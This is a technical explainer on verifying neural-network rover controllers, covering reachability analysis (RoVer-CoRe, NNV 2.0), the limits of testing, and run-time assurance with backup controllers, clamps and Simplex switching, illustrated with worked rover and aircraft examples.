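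For example, suppose a rover approaches a rock in steps of 10 cm, and its network stops it when the measured distance is 25 cm or less. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 10 cm, a rover within 10 cm of the rock measures at most 20 cm and always stops, so the backward reachable set contains no state outside the rock. With the same network but a sensor that can be wrong by up to 30 cm, a rover 5 cm from the rock may measure 35 cm and drive into it. One step earlier, a rover 15 cm away may measure 45 cm and move to 5 cm. After ten steps of this reasoning, the backward reachable set contains every position within 1 m of the rock.

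### RoVer-CoRe and the rover in the dark

The closest thing to such a proof for a planetary rover comes from Stanford University and JPL. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents the RoVer-CoRe method and applies it to a simulated rover driving among obstacles in the dark. NASA's Endurance concept for long drives through the lunar night inspired the example.

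The rover moves at a constant 1 m/s, and its controller chooses only how fast to turn. The rover's state consists of two coordinates and a heading, which it estimates by visual odometry. The estimates become less accurate in low light. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues assume that each coordinate can be wrong by up to 10 cm for every second since the lights were last on, and the heading by up to 0.02 radians. After five seconds in the dark, the estimate may be off by half a metre in each coordinate and nearly 6 degrees in heading.

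They checked a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the rover and carries out the start of each plan, and a neural network trained to imitate that controller.

The calculation for the network has two stages. In the first, α,β-CROWN finds the lowest and highest turning speeds the network could command at each grid point, given every estimation error possible by that time. The grid covers a 20 by 10 m area, all headings and five seconds, with 100 values for each of the four dimensions, or 100 million points. This stage took about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA 5090 graphics processor.

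The second stage works backwards from the obstacles. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside one. Let V(x, t) be the smallest such distance that the rover could reach between time t and the end of the five seconds if every error were as harmful as possible. At the end, V equals l. One small time step Δt earlier, it is approximately

V(x, t) = min[ l(x), min over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δt, t + Δt) ]

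where f describes how the rover moves and u runs over all the turning speeds between the two bounds from the first stage. If V is zero or less, the rover may collide. If V is positive, no sequence of allowed errors can make it collide within the five seconds. Solving the continuous version of this equation, named after Hamilton and Jacobi, took about 20 seconds.

The network's backward reachable sets were consistently larger than those of the controller it imitated. Some of the difference comes from imperfect imitation. The rest comes from loose bounds, because the second stage allows for the worst turning speed in the range even where the network would never command it. The guarantee is therefore conservative, but it holds for every state outside the set.

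Lin and colleagues also tried random testing, on the model-predictive controller rather than the network. From each grid state they simulated 10,000 drives with random estimation errors. These simulations missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, even though the results stabilized within the first 1,000 drives, which would normally suggest that more testing was pointless. For several of the missed states, RoVer-CoRe produced the exact sequence of errors that leads to a collision.

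Such a sequence is very unlikely if the errors are random, since they have to mislead the rover in just the wrong way at every moment. But visual odometry can drift steadily in one direction, for example when a shadow moves across the ground, and random sampling that treats each error as independent would rarely produce this drift.

The guarantee also holds only if the network's errors stay within the assumed limits. Lin and colleagues' other example is a taxiing aircraft that uses a network to estimate its position from camera images. They could prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway with error limits that covered 99.68% of the errors in a set of test images. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7%, the same controller was no longer safe.

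### Comparison with NNV 2.0

Lin and colleagues measured the gain from the backward calculation by comparing it with NNV 2.0, an established tool that represents reachable states as geometric shapes. They used a simpler problem with one round obstacle of 1 m radius, fixed error limits and a network with two layers of 128 ReLU units. The table gives the size of each tool's set of possibly unsafe states, in square metres times radians because the states combine position and heading.

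| Time ahead | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

At 1 m/s, a rover more than 3.5 m from the obstacle's centre cannot hit it within 2.5 seconds. All the positions inside that circle, combined with every possible heading, have a total volume of about 242. NNV's set has a volume of 365, so it must include many states from which a collision in that time is impossible.

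The reason is the wrapping effect. At each step the tool encloses the reachable states in a simple shape such as a box. The box includes some states the rover can't reach, and the next step starts from the whole box. A grid avoids this because it doesn't enclose the set in a shape. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all the time spans, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. A tighter setting of NNV reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but the computation it needed grew too fast for it to go much further ahead.

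### The headlight rule

The most practical result is a rule for when to turn on the headlights. Lin and colleagues first calculated which states would be unsafe even with the lights always on. They then treated those states as failures and worked backwards again, with the error growing while the lights were off. For each starting state, this gives the longest time the rover can drive with the lights off before it might enter one of those unsafe states.

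In simulation, the rule prevented collisions from starting states that had led to collisions in the dark, and it turned the lights on only when necessary. The lights came on slightly earlier for the network than for the model-predictive controller because the network had less margin. This is a good use of verification because it leaves the network unchanged and turns the proof's result into a simple rule that keeps the rover out of states the network can't handle.

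### Why the proof does not carry over to ERNEST

The rover in the dark has no suspension, never slips and drives on flat ground. Each of these simplifications matters for ERNEST.

RoVer-CoRe's grid has four dimensions, counting time. A grid with 100 points for each of the 45 inputs to ERNEST's network would have 100^45, or 10^90, cells. That slightly overstates the problem because the inputs aren't independent. The rover's weight, for instance, limits how the forces on the four wheels can combine. But a proof has to cover the state of the rover and the ground, not just what the network receives, and the soil alone could add many more variables. Even a drastically simplified model of the rover with ten variables would need 10^20 points. The backward stage of RoVer-CoRe handled about five million points a second, and at that rate one pass would take more than 600,000 years.

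*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names this "curse of dimensionality" as the weakness of reachability analysis in general. Tools that work with shapes don't need a grid, but NNV's results show how much precision they can lose with only three variables.

Contact with the ground causes a separate problem, because a small error in a wheel's height becomes a large error in force. In the simulator that trained ERNEST's network, Bouton and colleagues treat contact between a wheel and a rock as a stiff spring of 20,000 newtons per metre. If a verifier's bound on the height of a wheel is loose by 1 cm, its bound on the force is loose by 200 newtons. Each of ERNEST's wheels carries about 184 newtons on average on Earth, so that looseness would leave it unclear whether the wheel was supporting the rover or off the ground. The verifier would then compute all its bounds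 for the next step from this uncertain state.

Soft soil is no easier. Bouton and colleagues found that the formula for slip is discontinuous when a wheel is almost at rest, and that its value tended to jump rapidly between −1 and 1. They added smoothing terms to make the simulation run reliably. A verifier could use the smoothed formulas, but the proof would then depend on the smoothing too. ERNEST's crawl uses nearly stationary wheels as anchors, so the rover has wheels in this near-rest state for much of a climb.

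A proof is also limited by whatever the simulator leaves out. The simulated soil does not deform, so engineers might be able to prove that ERNEST never digs itself into a rut, but the proof would be worthless on real sand, which does deform.

Verification also requires a precise statement of what to prove. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network's expected behaviour is usually defined by a set of examples, which leaves the behaviour between them undefined. ERNEST's network doesn't even have examples of correct commands, only a reward for progress. Nobody can write a complete specification of "handles ripples well". A rule that the anchor wheel must always reach beyond the crest before pulling would be wrong, because the network sometimes does well by switching to the opposite wheel. Engineers can specify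 some limits precisely, such as a maximum tilt or motor torque, but a network that never moves would satisfy both.

Finally, a proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers need a new proof whenever they retrain the network. Rerunning an automatic proof is tolerable if it takes half an hour, as RoVer-CoRe's does, but much less so if it takes days. It is unworkable for a network that keeps learning as it drives.

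Bouton and colleagues consider formal validation a more fundamental open challenge than improving soil models or giving the network a longer memory of sensor readings. No work published since has solved it for a rover of this kind.

### Advances in 2026

Researchers have made progress on the calculation itself. A tool that analyses the network and the rover's motion separately ignores, at every time step, the fact that both depend on the same state. The same weakness made the simplest bound too loose in the two-unit example. The newest method, CLIPPER, addresses it by putting the network and the equations of motion for all the time steps into one graph (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). It encloses each curved function in the equations between flat surfaces, one above and one below, so that fast methods developed for networks can handle the whole graph. When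 the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can either split a ReLU unit or divide the range of a state variable, whichever looks more useful.

Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they call scalability the central obstacle because existing solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics found in real autonomous systems. CLIPPER should help most where the motion is smooth, because if a force jumps, any surfaces that bound it above and below must be at least as far apart as the size of the jump.

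*FABRIC* instead combines forward and backward calculations. Its new backward algorithms produce sets that contain only states certain to lead to the target. Once all the states in the forward calculation fall inside such a set, the calculation can stop before the rover reaches the target, which limits how far the errors can build up.

It may be easier to train networks that are easy to verify than to verify whatever training produces. Li and colleagues describe methods that train a controller together with a certificate, a second function whose values prove that the controller is stable or safe. For a rover, this would still require a trustworthy model of the soil, and it might reduce the rover's climbing ability. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes reachability analysis as a way to verify a restricted set of behaviours, since checking every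 behaviour of a system with infinitely many states is infeasible. This description is still fair after this year's advances.

### What testing adds

Engineers can test the network without equations for the soil by driving the rover on real sand. The results give a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. If the network fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

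The lower the failure rate, the more test runs it takes to demonstrate. To show a rate below one in 10,000, ERNEST would need 30,000 runs without a failure. At a minute each, the length of most of its training trials, that is 500 hours of driving. The rover can run for up to two hours on one battery pack, so the tests would take at least 250 charges, and the sand would have to be raked flat after each run. Engineers use simulation because 24 simulators running in real time could complete the same runs in less than a day. Clavière and colleagues cite an aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take some 340,000 years of flight without a failure.

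The limit of 3/n holds only for conditions like those in the test. A hundred runs over the same ripple are not a hundred independent runs, and a million simulated slopes without ruts provide no evidence about ruts. The limit also depends on how the tester draws the samples. If all 10,000 of Lin and colleagues' random drives from a given state were safe, the chance of a collision from that state, with errors drawn the same way, would probably be below 0.03%. A particular sequence of errors could still cause a collision every time.

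ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) also warns that random simulations of spacecraft test a finite number of points, and a network can fail unexpectedly between them. ESA's Advanced Concepts Team therefore describes whole patches of trajectories with polynomials and puts strict limits on the remaining error. This method suits spacecraft moving near each other because their paths are smooth, but it would be much harder to apply to a rover wheel bumping over a rock.

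Engineers can also choose tests more cleverly than at random. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes a project for ESA that did this for a simulated rover on an ExoMars-style mission, approaching a drilling site and taking a sample. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write a simplified, symbolic model of the rover and its surroundings. A model checker, a program that searches such a model systematically, finds sequences of events that lead to interesting situations.
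2. Software turns each sequence into detailed starting conditions for a simulator.
3. The simulator, 3DROV, runs the full rover software, including the learned parts.
4. An automatically generated checker examines the recorded run. It determines whether the rover met the requirement, whether small changes to the inputs would have altered the result, and whether the run really produced the intended situation.

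The project tried this on two models, neither of which controlled the rover's wheels. One was a learned model that estimated the resources the rover's activities would use. The other was a network that searched pictures for unusual objects while the rover drove across a grid.

The model checker's main advantage over random testing is that it can find awkward combinations that random sampling might never produce, such as a long drive followed by a low battery and an unexpected discovery. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* notes that large simulation campaigns soon produce more output than engineers can read, so automatic checking matters too. Solenix concludes that the approach is feasible and complements the tests done when a network is trained. However, the project measures coverage against the symbolic model, so if that model omits loose soil, the tests can reach full coverage without including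 any wheel slip.

### Uses of an incomplete proof

Direct verification is worth doing even when it can't cover the whole rover. A counterexample is often more useful than a proof, because engineers can see what went wrong and fix it. In the taxiing example, Lin and colleagues found one controller that corrected too strongly when it misjudged the aircraft's sideways position, and another that drifted off course while its estimates showed it aligned with the runway. Averaging over successful runs would not have explained these failures as clearly. They also found settings that stayed safe under the same errors.

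The largest partial proof here comes from Clavière and colleagues' study of ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Its network version replaces more than 2 GB of tables with about 3 MB of small networks. Clavière and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and constant speeds, and that the other aircraft doesn't turn. They divided the possible encounters into 198,764 groups and split the difficult ones further. They proved 90.3% of the initial states safe after about 12 days of computing.

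The remaining 9.7% are not necessarily dangerous. Only about 75% of the states were proved safe when the other aircraft approached from the left or right, against 85 to 100% elsewhere, so engineers could collect more training data for those encounters. Clavière and colleagues also suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever the aircraft meets an initial state that was not proved safe.

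A similar result for a rover would help engineers predict how often a backup controller has to step in. If they can prove that the network's own commands respect the limits in most states, a monitor will rarely need to reject them, provided the monitor's calculations aren't much more cautious than the proof. The rover then keeps most of the network's benefit. But the states covered by the proof may not account for most of the driving time. A rover with proofs for 90% of its states could still spend an entire climb in the other 10%, since steep, loose ground is both the hardest to verify and the reason for using the network.

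## Why a limit can hold whatever the network commands

Engineers can keep a rover within a limit by proving that the safety partition never lets it reach a state from which the backup controller couldn't save it, without proving anything about the network. This is usually easier because a backup controller only has to keep a system safe, not perform its task well. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) gives this as a reason for pairing such a filter with a learned controller. The proof is short and applies equally to a good network and a broken one, but its premises about the rover, the ground and the computer are hard to establish.

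### States that break no rule but are already lost

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the idea with a car driving towards a wall. The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The constraint set consists of the states that break no rule at this moment, so it includes every state in which the car hasn't reached the wall. In one of these states, the car is two feet from the wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 125 m to stop from that speed, so it will crash whatever anyone does.

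The safe set excludes such states. It contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the car within the constraint set permanently. In this example, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

To find the boundary of the safe set, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the deceleration under full braking. The car takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). The car is therefore in the safe set if

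d ≥ v²/(2a)

The highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2ad), where a is the car's deceleration. Hobbs and colleagues give the same curve for a = 1. If the car is moving away from the wall, every distance is safe.

The difference d − v²/(2a) is the stopping margin, the distance that would remain ahead of the car if it braked fully to a stop from now. Some safety filters monitor this quantity directly, including the base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026). During full braking, the speed falls at rate a, so d and the braking distance v²/(2a) both shrink at rate v. The margin therefore stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts braking inside the safe set never leaves it, which means the safe set is forward invariant under the backup controller. The constraint set is not forward invariant under any controller, because it includes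 states in which the car can no longer stop in time.

The safe set depends on the backup controller as well as on the car. If the backup controller brakes half as hard, the car needs twice the distance to stop, and some states that used to be safe no longer are.

For most machines, nobody can write the boundary as a simple formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the state being checked. It checks that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be permanently safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call the backup set. For a ground vehicle, these can be states where it is standing still in a safe place. A simulation only checks a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them. Engineers can use shorter time steps or add a margin to cover this.

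### The five premises

The guarantee for a rover is that a particular harm never happens, whatever the network commands. It rests on five premises:

1. **The constraints capture the harm.** If the rover stays in the constraint set, the harm doesn't happen. A tilt limit fails this test if the rover can slide into a crater without exceeding it.
2. **The backup controller keeps the rover in the safe set under every modelled disturbance.** A disturbance is anything that makes the rover move differently from the prediction, such as a slipping wheel. The model has to cover the disturbances that really occur, both while the backup controller is running and while the rover carries out a command that the monitor has passed.
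3. **The partition knows the rover's state within a stated error.** If the error in distance is at most 5 cm, a measured distance of 40 cm means that the rock is at least 35 cm away.
4. **The partition acts in time and alone commands the motors.** A correct rejection is useless if it arrives late or if the network can reach the motors by another route.
5. **The rover starts in the safe set.** The partition can't rescue a rover that was already lost when it took over.

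Other safety guarantees have similar conditions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a system that uses a backup controller to keep a spacecraft within a line-of-sight limit. Its guarantee depends on the model of motion, limits on the disturbances and actuators, and a verified backup set. The survey adds that a position estimator's reported uncertainty does not provide the required limit on disturbances. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the guarantee for all later steps depends on the filter finding the first command safe.

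On a rover, varying ground makes the second premise particularly hard to satisfy.

### The proof

At the start of each control period, the monitor receives a measurement of the rover's state and a command u from the network. It checks every path that the rover could follow during the period under u and the modelled disturbances, starting from every state that the rover could be in given the measurement error. If all these paths stay in the constraint set and end in the safe set, the monitor passes u. Otherwise, the backup controller runs for that period.

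The claim is that the rover is in the safe set at the start of every period. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim is true for the first period and that if it is true for one period, it is true for the next.

The claim is true for the first period because the rover starts in the safe set (premise 5). Now suppose that it is true at the start of some later period. There are two cases:

- The monitor passes u. The rover's real state is one of those the monitor considered (premise 3), and the real disturbance is one of those in the model (premise 2). The rover's real path is therefore among the paths that the monitor checked, so it ends in the safe set.
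- The monitor rejects u. The backup controller runs and keeps the rover in the safe set (premise 2).

These are the only two cases, because the partition acts in time and no other command reaches the motors (premise 4). In both cases, the rover starts the next period in the safe set. It also stays in the constraint set throughout each period, so the harm never happens (premise 1).

This proof uses only one fact about the network's command u: whether the monitor passed or rejected it. The proof therefore holds however the network calculated u, whatever terrain it trained on, and even if its inputs were wrong. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller". In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac prove a general version that also covers AI systems interacting with people. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes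 how the same reasoning supports several kinds of safety filter, provided that the system can stay indefinitely in the set where the backup plan ends.

This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying ERNEST's network directly, because the partition doesn't become harder to verify if engineers make the network larger. They still need a trustworthy model of the soil, but only one good enough to predict how the rover moves under the backup controller and to bound the effect of any command the partition passes over one period. If the backup controller just brakes, the rover's motion is much easier to predict than during a long crawl up a sandy slope.

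### A rover approaching a rock

Take a rover with the top speed and control period of ERNEST's network, 0.2 m/s and 0.5 seconds, and assume that it can always brake at 0.1 m/s². If the monitor passes a command for full speed, it can't intervene until the next period. By then the rover may have travelled another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m. Braking then takes 0.2²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2 m. The rover therefore needs 0.3 m of clearance. In general, at speed v with control period T, the clearance is

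D = vT + v²/(2a)

Suppose that the network has failed and always commands full speed. The rover is driving straight at a rock and is 0.55 m away at the first check:

| Time | Distance to rock | Stopping margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.55 m | 0.35 m | Monitor passes the command |
| 0.5 s | 0.45 m | 0.25 m | Monitor passes the command |
| 1.0 s | 0.35 m | 0.15 m | Monitor passes the command |
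| 1.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.05 m | Monitor rejects it and the rover brakes |
| 3.5 s | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | Rover has stopped |

Another half-second at full speed would use 0.1 m of the margin. At 1.5 seconds, only 0.05 m is left, so the monitor has to reject the command. The rover is already closer than 0.3 m at that point, but the guarantee still holds because the rover needs only 0.2 m if it brakes immediately. The monitor requires 0.3 m before it allows another period at full speed.

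A slower rover can get closer. The required clearance is 0.1 m at 0.1 m/s, and under the same assumptions it would be 0.53 m at 0.28 m/s, the speed ERNEST reached in the desert.

A real rover needs more room than this. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* lists what to allow for when a spacecraft approaches another object: braking distance, position error, movement during sensing and computation, and error in following commands. A rover's partition would have to increase the clearance by up to 0.4 m if it relied on a map that updates every two seconds, as ERNEST's does, and didn't correct for movement since the last update. With a measurement error of 5 cm as well, the clearance would be 0.75 m.

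The result also depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. If loose ground halves it to 0.05 m/s², the rover needs 0.4 m to stop from full speed. The rover in the table, which starts braking 0.25 m from the rock, would hit it at about 0.12 m/s. The monitor would have followed its rule correctly, so improving its program wouldn't help unless it used a more accurate figure for deceleration.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to drive a small rover along a corridor. Their monitor divided the surroundings into three zones with increasingly strict speed limits and triggered a safety stop in the innermost zone. They found the values for the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped and slid on the floor. Testing is sensible for a corridor, but a Mars rover crosses untested ground, so its engineers would have to assume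 weaker braking than they usually observe.

### Replacing the network with something worse

Since the proof makes no assumption about the network, it should still hold if a random-number generator replaces it. Suppose the generator picks a new speed between 0 and 0.2 m/s every half-second. The rover moves jerkily and takes about twice as long to get near the rock. It never hits the rock, because the monitor checks each random speed as it would a command from the network and rejects any that would leave too little room to brake.

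Run-time assurance has saved an aircraft without needing to identify why its primary controller, the pilot, had failed. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

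The same approach has also worked with badly trained neural networks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, describes a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The team deliberately trained it badly, for example by using only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened when the aircraft was heading too far from the centre line. These individual demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how reliable it is.

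A primary controller that searches for weaknesses is a harder test than one that acts at random. In September 2024, test pilots in a modified F-16 deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force while a run-time assurance system supervised them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system completed all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits, even when the pilot repeatedly steered towards the closed airspace. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system never commanded more than 4 g, but it used a simplified model of the aircraft's response, and the real aircraft overshot.

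This, including the small failure, is strong evidence for the argument. The limit failed because the model was inaccurate, which violates premise 2. If the model had been right, the pilots' persistence would not have mattered. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise argue that if a failure happens despite a hard guarantee, at least one of the guarantee's assumptions must have been false.

Hobbs and colleagues write that with run-time assurance, engineers don't need to repeat the safety proof when they change the primary controller, as they would with direct verification. In principle, the guarantee therefore covers a retrained network, and even one that keeps learning as it drives, like the one Levy and colleagues tested on ERNEST.

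This is a major advantage, but engineers can easily lose it by accident. Suppose they measure how ERNEST brakes during tests with the old network, which rarely spins its wheels. A retrained network may spin them often and dig ruts, so the rover slides further when it brakes or can't hold its position. The partition's second premise is then false, even though nobody has changed the partition. To keep the guarantee after retraining, engineers have to choose disturbance limits that cover anything a permitted command could do to the ground, not just what the old network tended to do.

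The failed network in the table keeps commanding full speed after the rover has stopped 5 cm from the rock. The monitor rejects the command every half-second, so the rover stays safe but makes no progress. The monitor would accept a command of up to about 0.06 m/s, but the network never gives one. ERNEST's network can't command reverse, so even a working version would have to steer around the rock.

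### Safety without progress

The guarantee covers safety (the rover never enters a forbidden state) but not progress (the rover gets its job done). Bajcsy and Fisac observe that "we could simply not turn it on" if safety were all that mattered.

Getting stuck in this way is a known problem with safety filters. In the simulations in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the initial controller avoided every obstacle, but many of its paths ended at unwanted resting points, some on the edges of obstacles. After the controller and the filter were trained together, the paths from the same starting points reached the target.

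The proof can't simply be extended to progress because progress has no last moment at which the monitor must act, as there is when a rover must brake to avoid a rock. A rover that only has to reach a ridge eventually can always wait another minute and still be able to reach it, so it can wait forever without any single command being the mistake.

According to *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), a filter can guarantee a requirement under any policy if every "until" condition in it has a time limit. "Reach the ridge within 1,000 steps" can therefore qualify, because there is a last moment at which the backup controller can take over and still arrive on time. But the backup controller must then be able to drive to the ridge. If engineers had a verified controller that could do this on difficult ground, they would have much less need for the network.

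Some guarantees cover more than avoiding damage but don't promise that the rover will finish its task. The method in *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) preserves a system's ability to return to a chosen set of states within a fixed time. For a rover, this could mean always being able to get back to firm ground within ten minutes, which requires a backup controller that can drive there, not just brake. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. According to the paper, earlier filters have focused mainly on immediate dangers such as collisions.

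The backup controller's behaviour also affects progress. In experiments with a battery-recycling robot, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that moving away from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Cofer's system can order the aircraft to slow down before ordering a stop, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A rover could benefit from the same option, because a stop can delay it far longer on Mars than in a laboratory. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, a human operator must acknowledge a safety stop before the network can drive again. A Mars rover with that rule could easily lose the rest of the sol.

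The evidence suggests that safety and progress do not always conflict. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) simulated a car racing around a track, using the same racing controller with several filters that calculated the safe set in different ways. The false-safe rate measures how often a method labelled unsafe states as safe, and the false-unsafe rate measures how often it labelled safe states as unsafe. They measured progress using gates along the track and averaged it over the runs without a collision.

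| Method for calculating the safe set | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical solution, used as the reference | – | – | 100% | 80 |
| High-order barrier function | 25.5% | 12.9% | 68% | 39 |
| Backstepping barrier function | 8.5% | 14.1% | 86% | 61 |
| Backup barrier function | 2.4% | 7.2% | 73% | 87 |
| Neural barrier function | 0.0% | 36.8% | 100% | 90 |

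The neural method wrongly labelled many safe states as unsafe, yet the car passed more gates with it than with the reference set. Perhaps the extra caution kept the car away from places where the filter would have made larger corrections. The high-order method did badly on both measures. A larger safe set therefore doesn't always mean more progress, at least for a racing car.

The backup method's results are more worrying for a rover. Its false-safe rate was only 2.4%, but the car still crashed in 27 of 100 runs. The car probably spent much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where such errors matter most. A rover climbing at the limit of its grip would also be near that edge. Engineers can't infer from a low false-safe rate that accidents will be equally rare.

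Training can make the network work better with the partition. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train with the same filter that will later supervise them, so they learn from the results of being overruled to avoid unnecessary interventions. ERNEST's network, by contrast, trained without a filter.

### Whether the network needs evidence of its own

People who use run-time assurance disagree about how much engineers still need to know about the primary controller. According to Cofer, a network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting the system's safety, and the network is responsible only for performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly holds that the network may be very capable but can act only while the run-time assurance allows it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee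 for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) goes further and considers a neural network unlikely to reach the standard of traditional safety-critical software by itself, although a monitor may make its safety achievable.

Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They state that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, but they also write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in safety and does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than robots, also describes run-time assurance as necessary but not a replacement for other evidence.

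These positions disagree about how far to trust the five premises. If all five are certainly true, evidence about the network adds nothing to the safety guarantee, but if they are only very likely, it matters how often the network relies on them.

Suppose the ground is looser than the model allows on one in every 1,000 occasions when the backup controller steps in, and the rover is lost each time this happens. A network that triggers the backup controller once a sol would lose the rover after about 1,000 sols on average. With the same partition, a network that triggers it 50 times a sol would lose the rover after about 20 sols on average.

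Hobbs and colleagues' caution is therefore right in practice, even though their theorem holds without it. However, the evidence about the network can be much weaker than a proof that it is safe. Engineers can run the network with the partition in simulation and on real ground, and count the runs in which the monitor rejects a command. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a rejection would show with 95% confidence that rejections occur in less than about 1% of runs. That much testing is realistic, but showing that the network alone almost never causes an accident would take an unrealistic number of runs.

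The network needs much stronger evidence if the partition depends on it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires monitors to receive trusted inputs and asks for assurance that no failure of the AI can cause the monitor to fail. In some designs, the complex function has to meet the same standard as the monitor, which makes the evidence more expensive. A rover's monitor might relax its tilt limit whenever the network reports firm rock. The monitor would then rely on the network for part of its estimate of the rover's state, and the proof would no longer hold for every network.

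Cofer also raises the more basic question of whether engineers can build a monitor and backup controller that are easier to verify than the network. They clearly can for a rover approaching a rock on firm, level ground, because the rule needs only one distance, one speed and a cautious estimate of braking. It is much less clear that they can for a rover that might slowly sink into sand, because the monitor has to detect the danger while the backup controller can still get the rover out.

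Hobbs and colleagues warn that adding a safety partition can make a system more complex and introduce more parts that can fail. They advise against it if a simple controller can meet the requirements, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. A rover can already drive on easy ground with rules that engineers wrote and can read, so the reason to use a network with a safety partition must be to handle ground where those rules fail.

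## Clamping, switching and filtering a network's commands

To keep the guarantee, a safety partition must stop every command that could take the rover out of the safe set. To choose what to send to the motors instead, it can clamp the command to a fixed range, switch to the backup controller, or look for the nearest safe command. It can also simulate the backup manoeuvre before approving any command. These methods can treat the same command very differently.

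In this example, a rover is at rest 0.25 m from a keep-out line and its network commands 0.2 m/s. As in the earlier rock example, the partition checks commands every 0.5 seconds and the rover can always brake at 0.1 m/s². We cautiously assume that the rover reaches any commanded speed at once.

### A fixed clamp

A clamp forces each command into a fixed range. For a speed command u, the calculation is

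clamped u = max(u_min, min(u_max, u))

A clamp with limits of 0 and 0.2 m/s changes a network's command of 5 m/s to 0.2 m/s and a command of −1 m/s to 0. Hobbs and colleagues call this a hard clamp, in contrast to smooth clamps such as the tanh function in the last layer of ERNEST's network. Even when a network has a smooth clamp, a hard clamp in the partition is useful because a computer fault could corrupt the output after the last layer.

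In the example, the clamp passes the command unchanged and the rover crosses the line after 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 seconds. Lowering the limit to 0.05 m/s would only delay the crossing to 5 seconds, because the limit does not depend on the distance to the line.

Clamps are suited to preventing harms that depend on the command alone, such as overloading a motor. Switching and filtering also need clamps, because a monitor can bound what might happen in the next half-second only if the commands that reach the motors stay within a known range.

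### Simplex: switching to the backup controller

The Simplex architecture sends either the network's command or the backup controller's, never a mixture. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe for a known safe set, the monitor passes the network's command only if the rover would still be in the safe set one period later, as in the earlier proof.

After half a second at 0.2 m/s, the rover would be 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 m from the line. It would need 0.2²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2 m to stop, so the predicted state is outside the safe set. The backup controller brakes, and the rover, already at rest, stays where it is. Half a second later the network commands 0.2 m/s again and the monitor rejects it again, so the rover never moves, even though it has 0.25 m of permitted ground ahead.

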